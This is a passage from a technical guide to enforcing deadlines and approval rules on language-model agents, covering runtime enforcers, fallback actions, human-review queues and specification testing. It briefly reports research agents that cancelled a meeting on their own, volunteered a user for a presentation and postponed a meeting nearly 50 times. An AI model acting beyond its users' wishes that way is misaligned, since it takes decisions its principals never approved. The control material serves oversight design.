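A formula that works in a monitor can have odd effects in an enforcer. Rule 2 is an example:

G(notify → (F≤20 ack ∨ F20–25 escalate))

WhyEnf treats "or" greedily. If it can't yet prove one side, it commits to the side it can cause. Nobody has acknowledged the notification when it is sent, so the enforcer would commit to escalating and do so by minute 25, even if the clinician acknowledged at minute 15. That run satisfies the formula, so the enforcer is still sound, but the senior gets a needless call. Hublet and colleagues concede that in such cases their method enforces a stricter rule than the one written.

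The alternative version of rule 2, G(notify → F≤25 (ack ∨ escalate)), avoids the problem. Its "or" is inside the "eventually", so the choice stays open until minute 25, and an earlier acknowledgement meets the obligation.

Rules 2 and 3 also clash in a technical way. To exclude contradictory formulas, WhyEnf requires that it either only causes or only suppresses events with a given name. Rule 2 needs it to cause an escalation, and rule 3 needs it to suppress one. The hospital can use two names, one for escalations by the agent and one for escalations by the enforcer:

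- Rule 2: G(first_notify → F≤25 (ack ∨ agent_escalate ∨ system_escalate))
- Rule 3: G(agent_escalate → ¬P<20 first_notify)

The enforcer causes its own escalation only at minute 25, so that escalation can't come too early.

A third problem is specifying the content of the action. If a formula requires a message to "some clinician", any clinician will satisfy it, and WhyEnf's algorithm fills in the value 0. Requiring the clinician to be on the duty roster makes the formula unenforceable, because the enforcer would then have to cause the roster entry too. It is easier to define one event, "send the standard message about result r", and let ordinary code look up the recipient.

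Finally, the requirement record for rule 1 treats the requirement as met on delivery, but software can only control sending. The enforcer therefore needs an earlier deadline for sending.

### How fast the enforcer must be

WhyEnf's guarantee holds only if the events reach the enforcer in the order in which they happened, and if the whole exchange fits between two clock ticks. Hublet and colleagues write the second condition as

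t > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E

Here t is the time between ticks, δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, δ_SE is the longest time a message takes to travel between the system and the enforcer, and δ_E is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. δ_SE counts twice because the report travels to the enforcer and the command travels back.

Suppose the hospital's system takes at most 0.2 seconds, each message at most 0.05 seconds and the enforcer at most 0.03 seconds. With two messages, the total is at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.33 seconds, well within a one-second tick. If the total exceeded one tick, a command could arrive after the tick, and the action would happen later than the enforcer was designed for.

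If the system asks a language model to write the notification each time the enforcer orders one, and the model takes 40 seconds, the system time rises to 40.2 seconds and the sum to 40.33, far more than one second. A one-minute tick would be longer than that sum and might be precise enough for a ten-minute deadline. But the condition has to be checked with the longest possible time, and the 40 seconds is a measurement, not a proven maximum.

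So the model should not be part of this loop. It can write its message in parallel and store the finished text, which the enforcer can use if it is ready in time.

### The latest safe moment

The enforcer should give the model as much time as possible while still meeting the deadline. Let d be the deadline and h the longest time the fallback action can take, from the decision to the discharge, including a margin for clock errors. If the enforcer starts the fallback at time s, the discharge comes no later than s + h, which is on time if s + h ≤ d. The enforcer can therefore safely wait for the model until d − h.

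An enforcer that checks the clock at intervals could miss that moment between two checks. With p for the time between checks, it may wait for the next one only if

now + p + h ≤ d

If the test fails, the enforcer must start the fallback immediately. This is still in time because the test passed at the previous check, which guaranteed that the fallback could wait until now.

For rule 1, the deadline is 10 minutes after the result. The fallback needs up to 2 minutes for delivery and 0.33 seconds for the exchange with the enforcer, and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds. These add up to an h of 2 minutes and 30.33 seconds. The enforcer checks every second.

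| Time since the result | Now + p + h | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 9:31.33 | Waits |
| 7:28 | 9:59.33 | Waits |
| 7:29 | 10:00.33 | Sends the standard message |

The message arrives by 9:59.33 even if every step takes its maximum time. The earlier cut-off at minute 8 left nothing for clock errors.

The cut-off doesn't move if the agent receives the result late. After a six-minute connection failure, the model has about a minute and a half left. If the failure lasts eight minutes, the cut-off has already passed, so the software should send the standard message immediately and alert the laboratory staff.

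The same calculation gives the latest time to start an escalation. If reaching the senior's phone takes up to a minute, the enforcer has to start 23 minutes and 29 seconds after the notification. With the clock margin, the agent can escalate from 20 minutes and 30 seconds after the notification, so it has just under three minutes before the enforcer acts.

If the model finishes its message at 7:29, the clinician could receive two notifications, or none if each program treats the notification as already sent by the other. The software should let only one program claim the task, and send any later text as a reminder that does not start a timer. The enforcer should also check that the notification was delivered, not just sent, and use another channel if delivery is not confirmed by 7:29.

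### The price of a fallback

A fallback action happens on time, but its content may be worse than the model's. For example, the hospital's standard message doesn't include the fact that the value has doubled since yesterday, which the model might have detected. That is acceptable for a critical result, which can't wait.

In other tasks the crude action can do harm. An automatic refund just before a 24-hour deadline may pay a fraudulent claim. A deletion can't be undone if the request turns out to be a mistake. An automatic "we have received your complaint" could satisfy a rule that requires an answer without helping the customer. If the action is irreversible or needs judgment, the fallback should hand the case to a person early enough for them to decide.

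A fallback can also hide how often the model is too slow. If 30% of notifications are the fallback's standard messages, the hospital still meets rule 1 every time. The log should therefore record which program sent each message.

For rule 1, the hospital could avoid the trade-off by sending the standard message as soon as the laboratory releases the result, and the model's summary when it is ready. The clinician then gets two messages about each result, but hears about it within minutes, and the 20-minute countdown to escalation starts earlier. This design is probably better wherever a simple message is enough for someone to start acting.

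### Delaying actions with automata

WhyEnf doesn't delay actions. Hublet and colleagues mention separate research on enforcers that do, and note that most enforcement tools take their rules as automata. When the rule is a timed automaton, a delaying enforcer queues each proposed action, uses the automaton's clocks to work out the earliest time at which the action would satisfy the guard, and releases it then.

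In the hospital's automaton, the guard on the escalation is n ≥ 20, where n counts the minutes since the notification. If the agent proposes an escalation when n is 18, the enforcer holds it for two minutes. If the agent proposes it when n is 26, the window has closed, so the enforcer has to discard the action or report a breach.

If the enforcer releases all actions in their original order, delaying an escalation for result A could make a notification about result B miss its deadline. A separate queue for each result prevents this. The enforcer should also answer the agent immediately, for example with "escalation scheduled for 14:26". Otherwise the agent waits for a response, and the call may time out.

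A hybrid automaton includes quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a room or the charge of a battery. An enforcer can then hold an action until a quantity reaches the right range. For example, it could delay a robot's departure until the battery holds enough charge for the trip back. The required delay depends on how fast the battery charges, so the enforcer needs a reliable lower limit on that rate.

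Engineers use a related idea in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a machine. A drone's controller may have to produce a new motor command every 20 milliseconds. If the command is late, a small program with its own timer, called a temporal enforcer, supplies a safe one instead, such as a command to hover. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, well-tested controller can take over from a more capable one that engineers can't fully verify.

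A language model resembles the capable controller, and the hospital's standard message resembles the command to hover. But a fallback that is always safe is harder to find for an agent than for a drone. A drone loses little by hovering for a moment before following the main controller's next command, while an agent can't take back a message or a payment.

### Tools for language-model agents

Tools built for language-model agents mostly control the order of actions. Before a tool call runs, Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, uses a logic solver to check whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If it wouldn't, Agent-C makes the model try again. With open models, it can go back a few tokens and have the model choose a different tool or argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole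 new call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it, and GPT-5 improved from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Open models improved the most at following the rules, from an average of 38% to 100%.

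Agent-C's rules refer to positions in the trace, not to clock time. They can require a later action, for example that the agent closes every file it opens. If the model ends the session with a file still open, Agent-C reports an error but doesn't close the file. Each rejected call also takes time, because the model has to generate another. The developer should limit the number of attempts before an urgent action.

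ContrAgent, from Xiao and colleagues, turns each rule into a finite automaton, so checking a call requires no language model and takes a fraction of a millisecond. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on 280 tasks from seven areas, including banking and healthcare.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
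| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| The procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the instructions alone led to a refusal in only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the refusal rate with ContrAgent stayed at 98%. ContrAgent enforces the rules from outside the model, so using a weaker model doesn't make enforcement less reliable.

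ContrAgent's temporal operators count the agent's actions, not minutes. It can require a specific tool call next, and it rejects every other call until the agent makes that one. This gives an agent that keeps acting a strong incentive to make the required call, but has no effect on an agent that does nothing.

ContrAgent can also compare a number in a tool call with a limit. If trusted software, not the agent, added the minutes since the notification to each escalation request, ContrAgent could enforce rule 3 by rejecting any value below 20. But it checks rules only when an event occurs, so it would not send a notification at 7:29. A developer can use Agent-C or ContrAgent for rules about order and add a timer with a fallback action for deadlines.

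### Closing a contract without the agent's help

The hospital controls both its agent and its enforcer. But if a family hires a travel agency's agent, the two sides may not trust each other to keep a deadline. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a program called the Airlock for such cases. The Airlock holds the money and credentials for the job, and the agent can act only through it. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the call. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof fails.

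In the main example, the agency's agent has 30 days to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee. If the agent proves the job is done, the Airlock pays the fee without further approval from the family. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds the family.

The refund doesn't depend on the agent, because the Airlock itself runs a control step between the agent's calls. This step applies the test for the latest safe moment, now + p + h ≤ d, where h is here the longest time that closing the contract can take. If the test succeeds, the control step waits another period, and if it fails, the step closes the contract.

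Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs jobs on rented computers under a contract that must close by 17:00. Stopping the jobs takes up to three minutes, and the control step checks every five minutes. At 16:50, waiting for the next check would still allow the contract to close by 16:58, so it waits. At 16:55, waiting could delay closing until 17:03, so it stops the jobs and closes the contract by 16:58.

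The same method can keep spending within a budget. Suppose the limit is 100 euros and the jobs cost at most 2 euros a minute. If the bill is 80 euros, waiting another five minutes and then taking three to stop the jobs could raise it to 96 euros, which is within the limit. If the bill is already 90 euros, the same delay could raise it to 106, so the control step stops the jobs now, and the final bill is at most 96 euros. The contract can stay open if there is time left before the deadline.

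Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, once a contract with a deadline has started, either payment or termination begins by the deadline, whatever the agent does. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool covers everything the tool can do, including how long a call may last.
- The control step can keep the contract's conditions from every permitted situation.
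- The Airlock runs as specified, with no unplanned pauses.
- The Airlock's records, including its clock, match the world, and the conditions express what the parties want.
- The agent can't act on anything the contract protects except through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's honesty or speed. The control step keeps running while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it, so a slow language model can't delay the closing.

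A slow tool can prevent the required action from happening in time. The Airlock runs tool calls and control steps one after another, so if a booking site hangs for an hour, no control step runs in that time. The proof for a booking call must therefore show that the call will end early enough. This is possible only if the tool has a reliable time limit. A simple timeout may not be enough, because the site could still complete the booking after the Airlock has stopped waiting.

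The Airlock can also miss a deadline because of a pause, for example if its computer is suspended at 16:50 and wakes at 17:30. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using permissions that expire unless the Airlock renews them, so that the agent's jobs would stop even during a pause. Short gaps between steps are easier to handle. If a gap can last up to ten seconds, the control step adds ten seconds to the waiting time in its test.

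The guarantee covers how the contract ends but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the work. If the agent can't find a proof for a booking, the booking doesn't happen, so the family gets its money back but has no trip. A computer has checked the theorems, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough in practice.

The hospital can use a control step without requiring a proof for every call, because checking its timing rules only means comparing timestamps. A refund would not help a patient, so the control step should send the standard message at 7:29 and leave the agent running for the next result.

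## Reaching a person before the window closes

Software can send the hospital's standard message on time, but rule 4 still depends on how quickly a clinician responds. The same is true of any requirement that needs a person's judgment, such as approving a large payment. The developer can still choose when the agent asks and what happens if nobody answers.

### Working back from the deadline

An escalation has seven steps. The agent detects that it needs a person, decides to ask, and delivers the request. The request waits in a queue until someone is free. That person reads it and decides, and the agent must finish carrying out the decision before the window closes.

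Suppose a purchasing agent finds an offer that expires at 16:00, and a manager has to approve the order. Subtracting each step's duration from 16:00 in turn, starting with the last step, gives the latest time each step can start. The durations are invented averages.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the order needs approval | 5 minutes | 15:35 |
| Decide to ask and write the request | 3 minutes | 15:40 |
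| Deliver the request | 1 minute | 15:43 |
| Wait in the queue | 8 minutes | 15:44 |
| Read | 3 minutes | 15:52 |
| Decide | 3 minutes | 15:55 |
| Place the order | 2 minutes | 15:58 |

The agent has to send the request by 15:43. If the offer only arrives at 15:50, there is no time to ask, and the agent should immediately do whatever the company has chosen for when nobody answers.

A manager can read and answer a request faster if it states the choice, the deadline and the consequence of not replying. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that the approval prompt was uninformative in 31 of 290 reports, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do.

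The least certain entry in the table is the wait in the queue, because it depends on everyone else's requests.

### How long a request waits

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies queueing theory to this step. Its framework, named for state, action space, reward and constraints, specifies an agent's rules and the points at which software enforces them. Every rule that refers an action to a person must include a reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo the action without growing costs. If no reviewer can respond within that period, the software denies the action.

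In Besanson's sample configuration, purchase orders of €50,000 or more go to two managers, who take six minutes each on average. The software denies an order after ten minutes without a decision. The agent hasn't placed the order by then, so there is nothing to undo, and the ten minutes only limit the wait.

The mean wait follows from the Erlang-C formula, which comes from telephone engineering. Let λ be the number of requests per hour, μ the number that one reviewer can handle per hour, and c the number of reviewers. Then

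mean wait = P_wait / (cμ − λ)

Here P_wait is the probability that all reviewers are busy when a request arrives, and cμ − λ is the spare capacity. For two reviewers, P_wait equals a²/(2 + a), where a = λ/μ.

Suppose 15 orders an hour need approval and two managers can each handle ten an hour. Then a is 1.5 and P_wait is 2.25/3.5, or 64%. The spare capacity is 20 − 15 = 5 orders an hour, so the mean wait is 0.643/5 of an hour, or 7.7 minutes. This passes Besanson's test, which compares the mean wait with the ten-minute window.

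But many requests wait much longer than the mean. The share that waits longer than a time t is P_wait · e^(−(cμ − λ)t). For ten minutes, or one-sixth of an hour, that is 0.643 · e^(−5/6), or 28%. A third manager makes a large difference:

| | Two managers | Three managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time each manager is busy | 75% | 50% |
| Mean wait | 7.7 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Requests that wait longer than 10 minutes | 28% | 2% |
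| Requests without a decision after 10 minutes | 50% | 24% |
| Time by which 95% of requests have a decision | 39 minutes | 20 minutes |

The last two rows include the time for reading and deciding. In this model, 19% of reviews take more than ten minutes even without any wait, so adding managers could not bring the share of undecided requests below 19%. The company would need a longer window or shorter reviews.

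The latest time an agent can ask also depends on the slow cases. With two managers, an agent that asks at 15:43 gets its decision too late for about 37% of orders, even though the average times fit within the deadline. To get 95% of decisions in time, it has to ask by 15:18 with two managers or by 15:37 with three. A company should therefore decide what share of decisions can be late and calculate the cutoff from that share instead of from the average.

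These figures hold only if requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The model also assumes that the managers are equally fast, never take breaks, and handle requests in order of arrival, and that no request leaves the queue without a decision. An office is less regular. If one manager goes to lunch, the other can handle only ten of the 15 requests that arrive each hour, so the queue grows by five an hour. If 20 requests arrive together after a network failure, the last one waits far longer than the table shows. Automatic denial shortens the wait for the remaining requests, because expired ones leave the queue.

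A long queue may also give reviewers a reason to check each draft less carefully. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people who check AI output, points out that every minute spent on one draft delays all the other waiting tasks. If reviewers rush to avoid these delays, waiting times could look acceptable while the quality of the decisions falls.

Sending managers fewer requests can help as much as hiring more managers. If two managers receive ten orders an hour instead of 15, the share that waits longer than ten minutes falls from 28% to 6%. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing down doesn't help a request whose deadline is near, so the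 company should pause other work first.

### When nobody answers

If the window is about to close without an answer, the agent can treat the action as denied, treat it as allowed, keep holding it, or pass the question to another person. If the developer sets no time limit, the agent keeps holding. An agent that waits forever takes no unapproved action, but it can miss every deadline without anyone noticing. The software therefore needs a way to determine whether anyone is there to answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists this among 30 design decisions for agent software, since a schedule or another agent can start the agent's work instead of a person.

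*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how researchers at the University of Southern California used agents to manage their own meetings. In the first version, an agent that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply. When none came, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room. In the next version, the agent acted on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

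The usual recommendation is to deny the action if no reviewer answers in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) bases this on the security principle of fail-safe defaults, under which an action needs explicit permission. Silence is not permission, since the reviewer may be asleep or may never have received the request. Besanson adds that allowing actions when no reviewer is available would remove human oversight just when the load is highest. An attacker who controlled the agent could exploit such a rule by flooding the reviewers with requests. A company can also usually place a denied order the next day, whereas it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

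Treating silence as denial is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When a clinician hasn't read a critical result, the delay is dangerous, and an agent that doesn't call a senior colleague because nobody has answered makes it longer. Scerri and colleagues account for this by valuing a decision at time t as its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting until t, which can grow until the deadline. A person may decide better than the agent, but a good decision that comes too late can be worth less than a mediocre one made in time.

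Passing the question on avoids both kinds of error if someone else is available. Scerri and colleagues write such plans as timed sequences. For example, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A longer sequence can name several people. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for teams of agents, sends an unanswered question to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original goal and the available evidence. It first checks that the recipient can answer without needing the asking agent's work, because otherwise the two would wait for each other forever.

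Contacting each additional person uses up part of the window. If each person independently answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, trying two people in turn gets an answer 96% of the time but may take 20 minutes. In the hospital's slowest run, only ten minutes remain for the on-call senior, so there is no time to try a third person. Independence is also doubtful in a hospital, where one emergency can occupy everyone at once.

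Sometimes the agent can postpone the deadline instead. The meeting agents could postpone a meeting to give their users more time, but one of them did so almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. An agent that can postpone a deadline needs a limit on how often it may do so.

### A test for choosing the default

The same agent may need different defaults for different actions. For each requirement, a developer can compare the outcome if nobody acts before the window closes with the outcome if software takes a prepared action without a person's answer. The developer should consider the worst plausible harm in each case and whether anyone could repair it later.

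| Harm if nobody acts | Harm if software acts without an answer | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or repairable | Serious | Deny | Order goods for €60,000 |
| Serious | Small or repairable | Allow | Call the on-call senior about an unread result |
| Serious | Serious | Pass to another person | Change a patient's medication |
| Small or repairable | Small or repairable | Hold until a set date | Publish an internal newsletter |

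Calling the senior doctor takes a few minutes of their time, and a patient could die if a result goes unread, so the agent should be able to call without approval. Changing the medication should require approval because a wrong dose can cause serious harm, but so can a dose missed while the agent waits for an answer. For such actions, the agent has to start asking early enough to reach several people, and the hospital must decide beforehand who is ultimately responsible if all of them are busy.

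The right default can also change with the time of day. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rules for handing control to a person must account for uncertainty about whether an action is reversible and whether people are available. Outside office hours, Besanson's configuration sends urgent orders to an on-call manager and denies them if the manager can't be reached. A night-time plan for an unread critical result would instead need a second number to call.

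### Asking too early and too often

An agent that asks about everything as early as possible gives people the most time to answer, but also fills their queue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss permission prompts. The sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes the same behaviour. In 80 of its 290 reports, actions went through without review, often because users preferred that to answering hundreds of prompts per session.

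In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who become less reliable as their load grows. Sending them every action let more dangerous actions through than sending only a selection. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show what balance is best for real people.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models the timing of questions from several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information. In every period, it can search existing records for that information or continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

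An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. Suppose a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time but still has to calculate costs. It can ask immediately and calculate while it waits. An agent that has finished its calculations would have nothing to do while it waited, so it may do better to search earlier orders first. In one numerical example, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

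This works only if asking doesn't stop the agent. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that gives the agent an estimated wait for each approval and lets it work on other tasks until the answer arrives. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can also keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. In their example, that option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the person answers more questions. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

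The correct order for two questions can also depend on what else is waiting, so questions can't be ranked correctly one at a time. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If task C then arrives and only the person can resolve it, the person should answer B first. A's agent can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds the answer, the person can move on to C.

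Wang and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with language-model agents on purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, the method's total cost was 11% lower than that of a method that ignored the other agents' questions. The savings varied widely across the ten groups of tasks in that setting, and a script that always answered correctly stood in for the person.

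The model has no deadlines, so it assigns the same penalty to each period of delay, whether or not a window closes during it. For requests like the hospital's, the queue should also show when each answer will stop being useful, so that a reviewer doesn't answer a routine question while an urgent one expires.

### Approvals that expire

If an agent asks for approval early, the situation may change before it acts, leaving it with what *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls a stale approval. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. One agent asks a manager to approve a transfer of 1 credit. While the manager is considering it, another agent spends the last credit. The manager then approves the transfer, which was within the limit when the agent asked but would now bring the total to 11.

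Software can check the budget again after the manager approves a request, or reserve the credit while the manager decides. A second check doesn't block other work, but the manager's review is wasted if the credit has been spent by then. A reservation keeps the credit available for the request but prevents anyone else from using it, so it needs a deadline in case the manager never replies.

*Faramesh* (2026) describes software that records a person's approval and then checks the action again, against the current situation, before the action can start. Developers can't assume that their tools do this. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), two common agent frameworks don't reread the approval policy or the state of outside systems when the approved tool runs. A late approval also shouldn't revive an order the software has already denied.

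How long an approval stays valid depends on how fast the situation changes. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network, using programs rather than people as approvers. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals that were correct at first had become wrong eight simulation steps later.

Shraga and colleagues then gave each approval its own expiry time, calculated by dividing the distance to the safety limit by the recent speed of change. For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its messages and currently loses 6%, with the loss rate changing by half a percentage point per step, the approval lasts eight steps. After that, the software uses a fallback. This method reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. A sudden change can still invalidate an approval before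 its estimated expiry.

An expiry time limits how early an agent can usefully ask. Suppose the purchasing company places all its orders at 15:58, and a manager's approval is valid for 30 minutes because prices change. An approval given before 15:28 would expire before the orders are placed, so the agent should not ask before then. With two managers, it has to ask by 15:18 to get 95% of decisions in time, so no time meets both limits. With three managers, it can ask between 15:28 and 15:37.

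The company could also let approvals last longer and have software compare the price at 15:58 with the one the manager approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests to renew approval tire people and lead them to grant broad standing permissions, while too few requests leave outdated permissions in force. With the price check, the agent would have to ask again only if the price had changed. The check should happen early enough to leave time for another answer.

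## Checking the specification and testing the agent

A monitor or enforcer can work perfectly and still apply the wrong rule if its formula doesn't capture what the policy's writer intended. Before relying on the agent, a hospital has to check that the formulas match the policy and that the finished system still follows them when some of its parts fail.

### Formulas written by language models

A developer who doesn't know temporal logic may ask a language model to write the formula. For rules with time limits, recent models get it wrong about half the time. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, each with a formula in signal temporal logic (STL). Most of the requirements need a calculation first, such as converting "half an hour" into 1,800 seconds. The researchers trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to leave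 these calculations to ordinary code.

An automatic comparison with the reference formulas accepted 51% of the small model's English translations and 26% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. People who checked 100 English cases accepted 53% of each model's translations. The automatic comparison had rejected many of Claude's formulas that were written differently from the references but had the right meaning. On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, the two models scored 54% and 53%.

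Asking the model several times and checking whether its answers agree still misses many errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and it still got between 42% and 55% of STL translations wrong, depending on their complexity. They then drew five translations of each requirement. The translations were wrong 78% of the time when the five disagreed and 37.5% of the time when they agreed. As a second check, they had a model translate the formula back into English and compared the result with the original sentence.

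Wang and colleagues combined the two checks and set the threshold so that the software would accept a wrong formula for at most 10% of all requirements. The software then accepted only about 35% of the translations, so more than a quarter of the accepted formulas (about 10 out of 35) could still be wrong.

Results for untimed LTL vary more. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly when asked directly. It found 98.5% of the individual conditions but often combined them incorrectly. In the researchers' method, the model breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. This raised the number of correct formulas to 99 (88.4%), and engineers who looked at the trees corrected the other 13 within ten minutes. But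 the researchers left out requirements such as "response within 5 seconds", which LTL can't express, so these results don't show how well the method would translate deadlines.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six newer models on 15 requirements, five times each. On the first attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Several models wrote a formula that allowed the override when neither condition applied but didn't forbid it when one did. Such a formula looks reasonable, but a monitor that used it would never report a forbidden override.

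The requirements differ too much between studies for these figures to show that time limits alone make translation harder. Only the study by Wang and colleagues tested both timed and untimed formulas with the same model, and the untimed ones were wrong slightly more often.

### Can people who don't know logic check a formula?

Newcomb and Ochoa want non-experts to be able to check the formulas with the help of a short explanation from the model and a picture of the formula as a timeline. But they judged all 450 formulas themselves and didn't test whether non-experts could.

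An earlier experiment gives reason for doubt. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, whether a timed specification guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including ones that allowed the team to lose, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Presenting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

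The game is harder to judge than a single hospital rule, but showing the rule's author an English version of the formula and asking "Is this right?" still risks this kind of mistaken approval.

### A review with example traces

A rule's author can instead judge traces, which are short accounts of what the agent did. The developer writes traces with events just before, at and just after each time limit. The author decides whether the agent behaved correctly in each one, without knowing the formula's result. The developer then evaluates the formula on the same traces. Every disagreement points to a mistake in the formula or to a decision that the author hasn't made yet.

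Here are five traces for the hospital's rules 2 and 3. In each, the first notification reaches the clinician at 14:00:00, and nothing else happens until 14:40 apart from the event in the first column. In the alternative version of rule 2, a late acknowledgement removes the duty to escalate.

| What happens | Rule 2, original | Rule 2, alternative | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent escalates at 14:19:59 | Broken | Met | Broken |
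| 2. The agent escalates at 14:20:00 | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. The clinician acknowledges at 14:20:01 | Broken | Met | Met |
| 4. The agent escalates at 14:25:00 | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. The agent escalates at 14:25:01 | Broken | Broken | Met |

The author sees only the first column. If she considers trace 3 acceptable, the hospital needs the alternative version. Trace 1 raises the smaller question of whether one early call should count as two breaches, as it does in the original version. If she says one second doesn't matter in trace 5, the hospital needs either a later deadline or a stated tolerance.

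A good trace satisfies one plausible formula and violates another. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) discusses the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The robot may have to avoid A whether it goes to B or C, or only on the way to C. The paper suggests showing the user possible routes. If one route crosses A and reaches B after eight seconds, the user's acceptance or rejection of it would show which reading they meant. According to *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), "Every request is followed by a grant" has at least three readings: the grant may come in the same step, in the next step, or at any later step.

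Software can also choose the traces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that keeps a list of every formula that fits the answers so far, up to 5.1 million. It picks two formulas, finds a trace that only one of them accepts, and requests a verdict on that trace, which eliminates at least one formula. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more on average to identify the right formula. These formulas had no time limits, so the hospital would still need its boundary traces. A program also gave the verdicts in place of a person, so the tests don't show how reliably a busy clinician would answer.

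The hospital should also add traces for mistakes that don't involve a boundary, such as one in which the agent sends a reminder at 14:12 and escalates at 14:21, and another with two results but only one notification. Once the author has given her verdict on each trace, the traces can serve as automatic tests that rerun whenever someone edits a formula.

### A simulated clock

Testing rule 4 in real time takes 45 minutes per run, so the test software should supply a simulated clock. If all the agent's programs read that clock, the test can move from minute 10 to minute 35 instantly.

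In a test of deadlines, the clock has to advance even if the agent does nothing. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, contrasts the platform's continuous time with that of VendingBench, an earlier test in which time passes only when the agent acts. An agent that stops acting in such a test never misses a deadline, because the clock stops too. In *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests built on the ARE platform, GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks.

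The simulated clock must also count the time the model spends working. If the clock stops while the model writes, a model that needs 12 minutes appears to answer immediately. The test software can measure the response time with an outside timer, like the one in *AgentTime*, and hold back the response until the simulated clock has advanced by that amount.

### Six tests for the hospital agent

The next table gives a test for each of six faults. The tests are for the design developed so far, in which software sends a standard message 7 minutes and 29 seconds after the result if the model hasn't finished. Times are measured from the result unless noted otherwise.

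| Test | Failure it exposes | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
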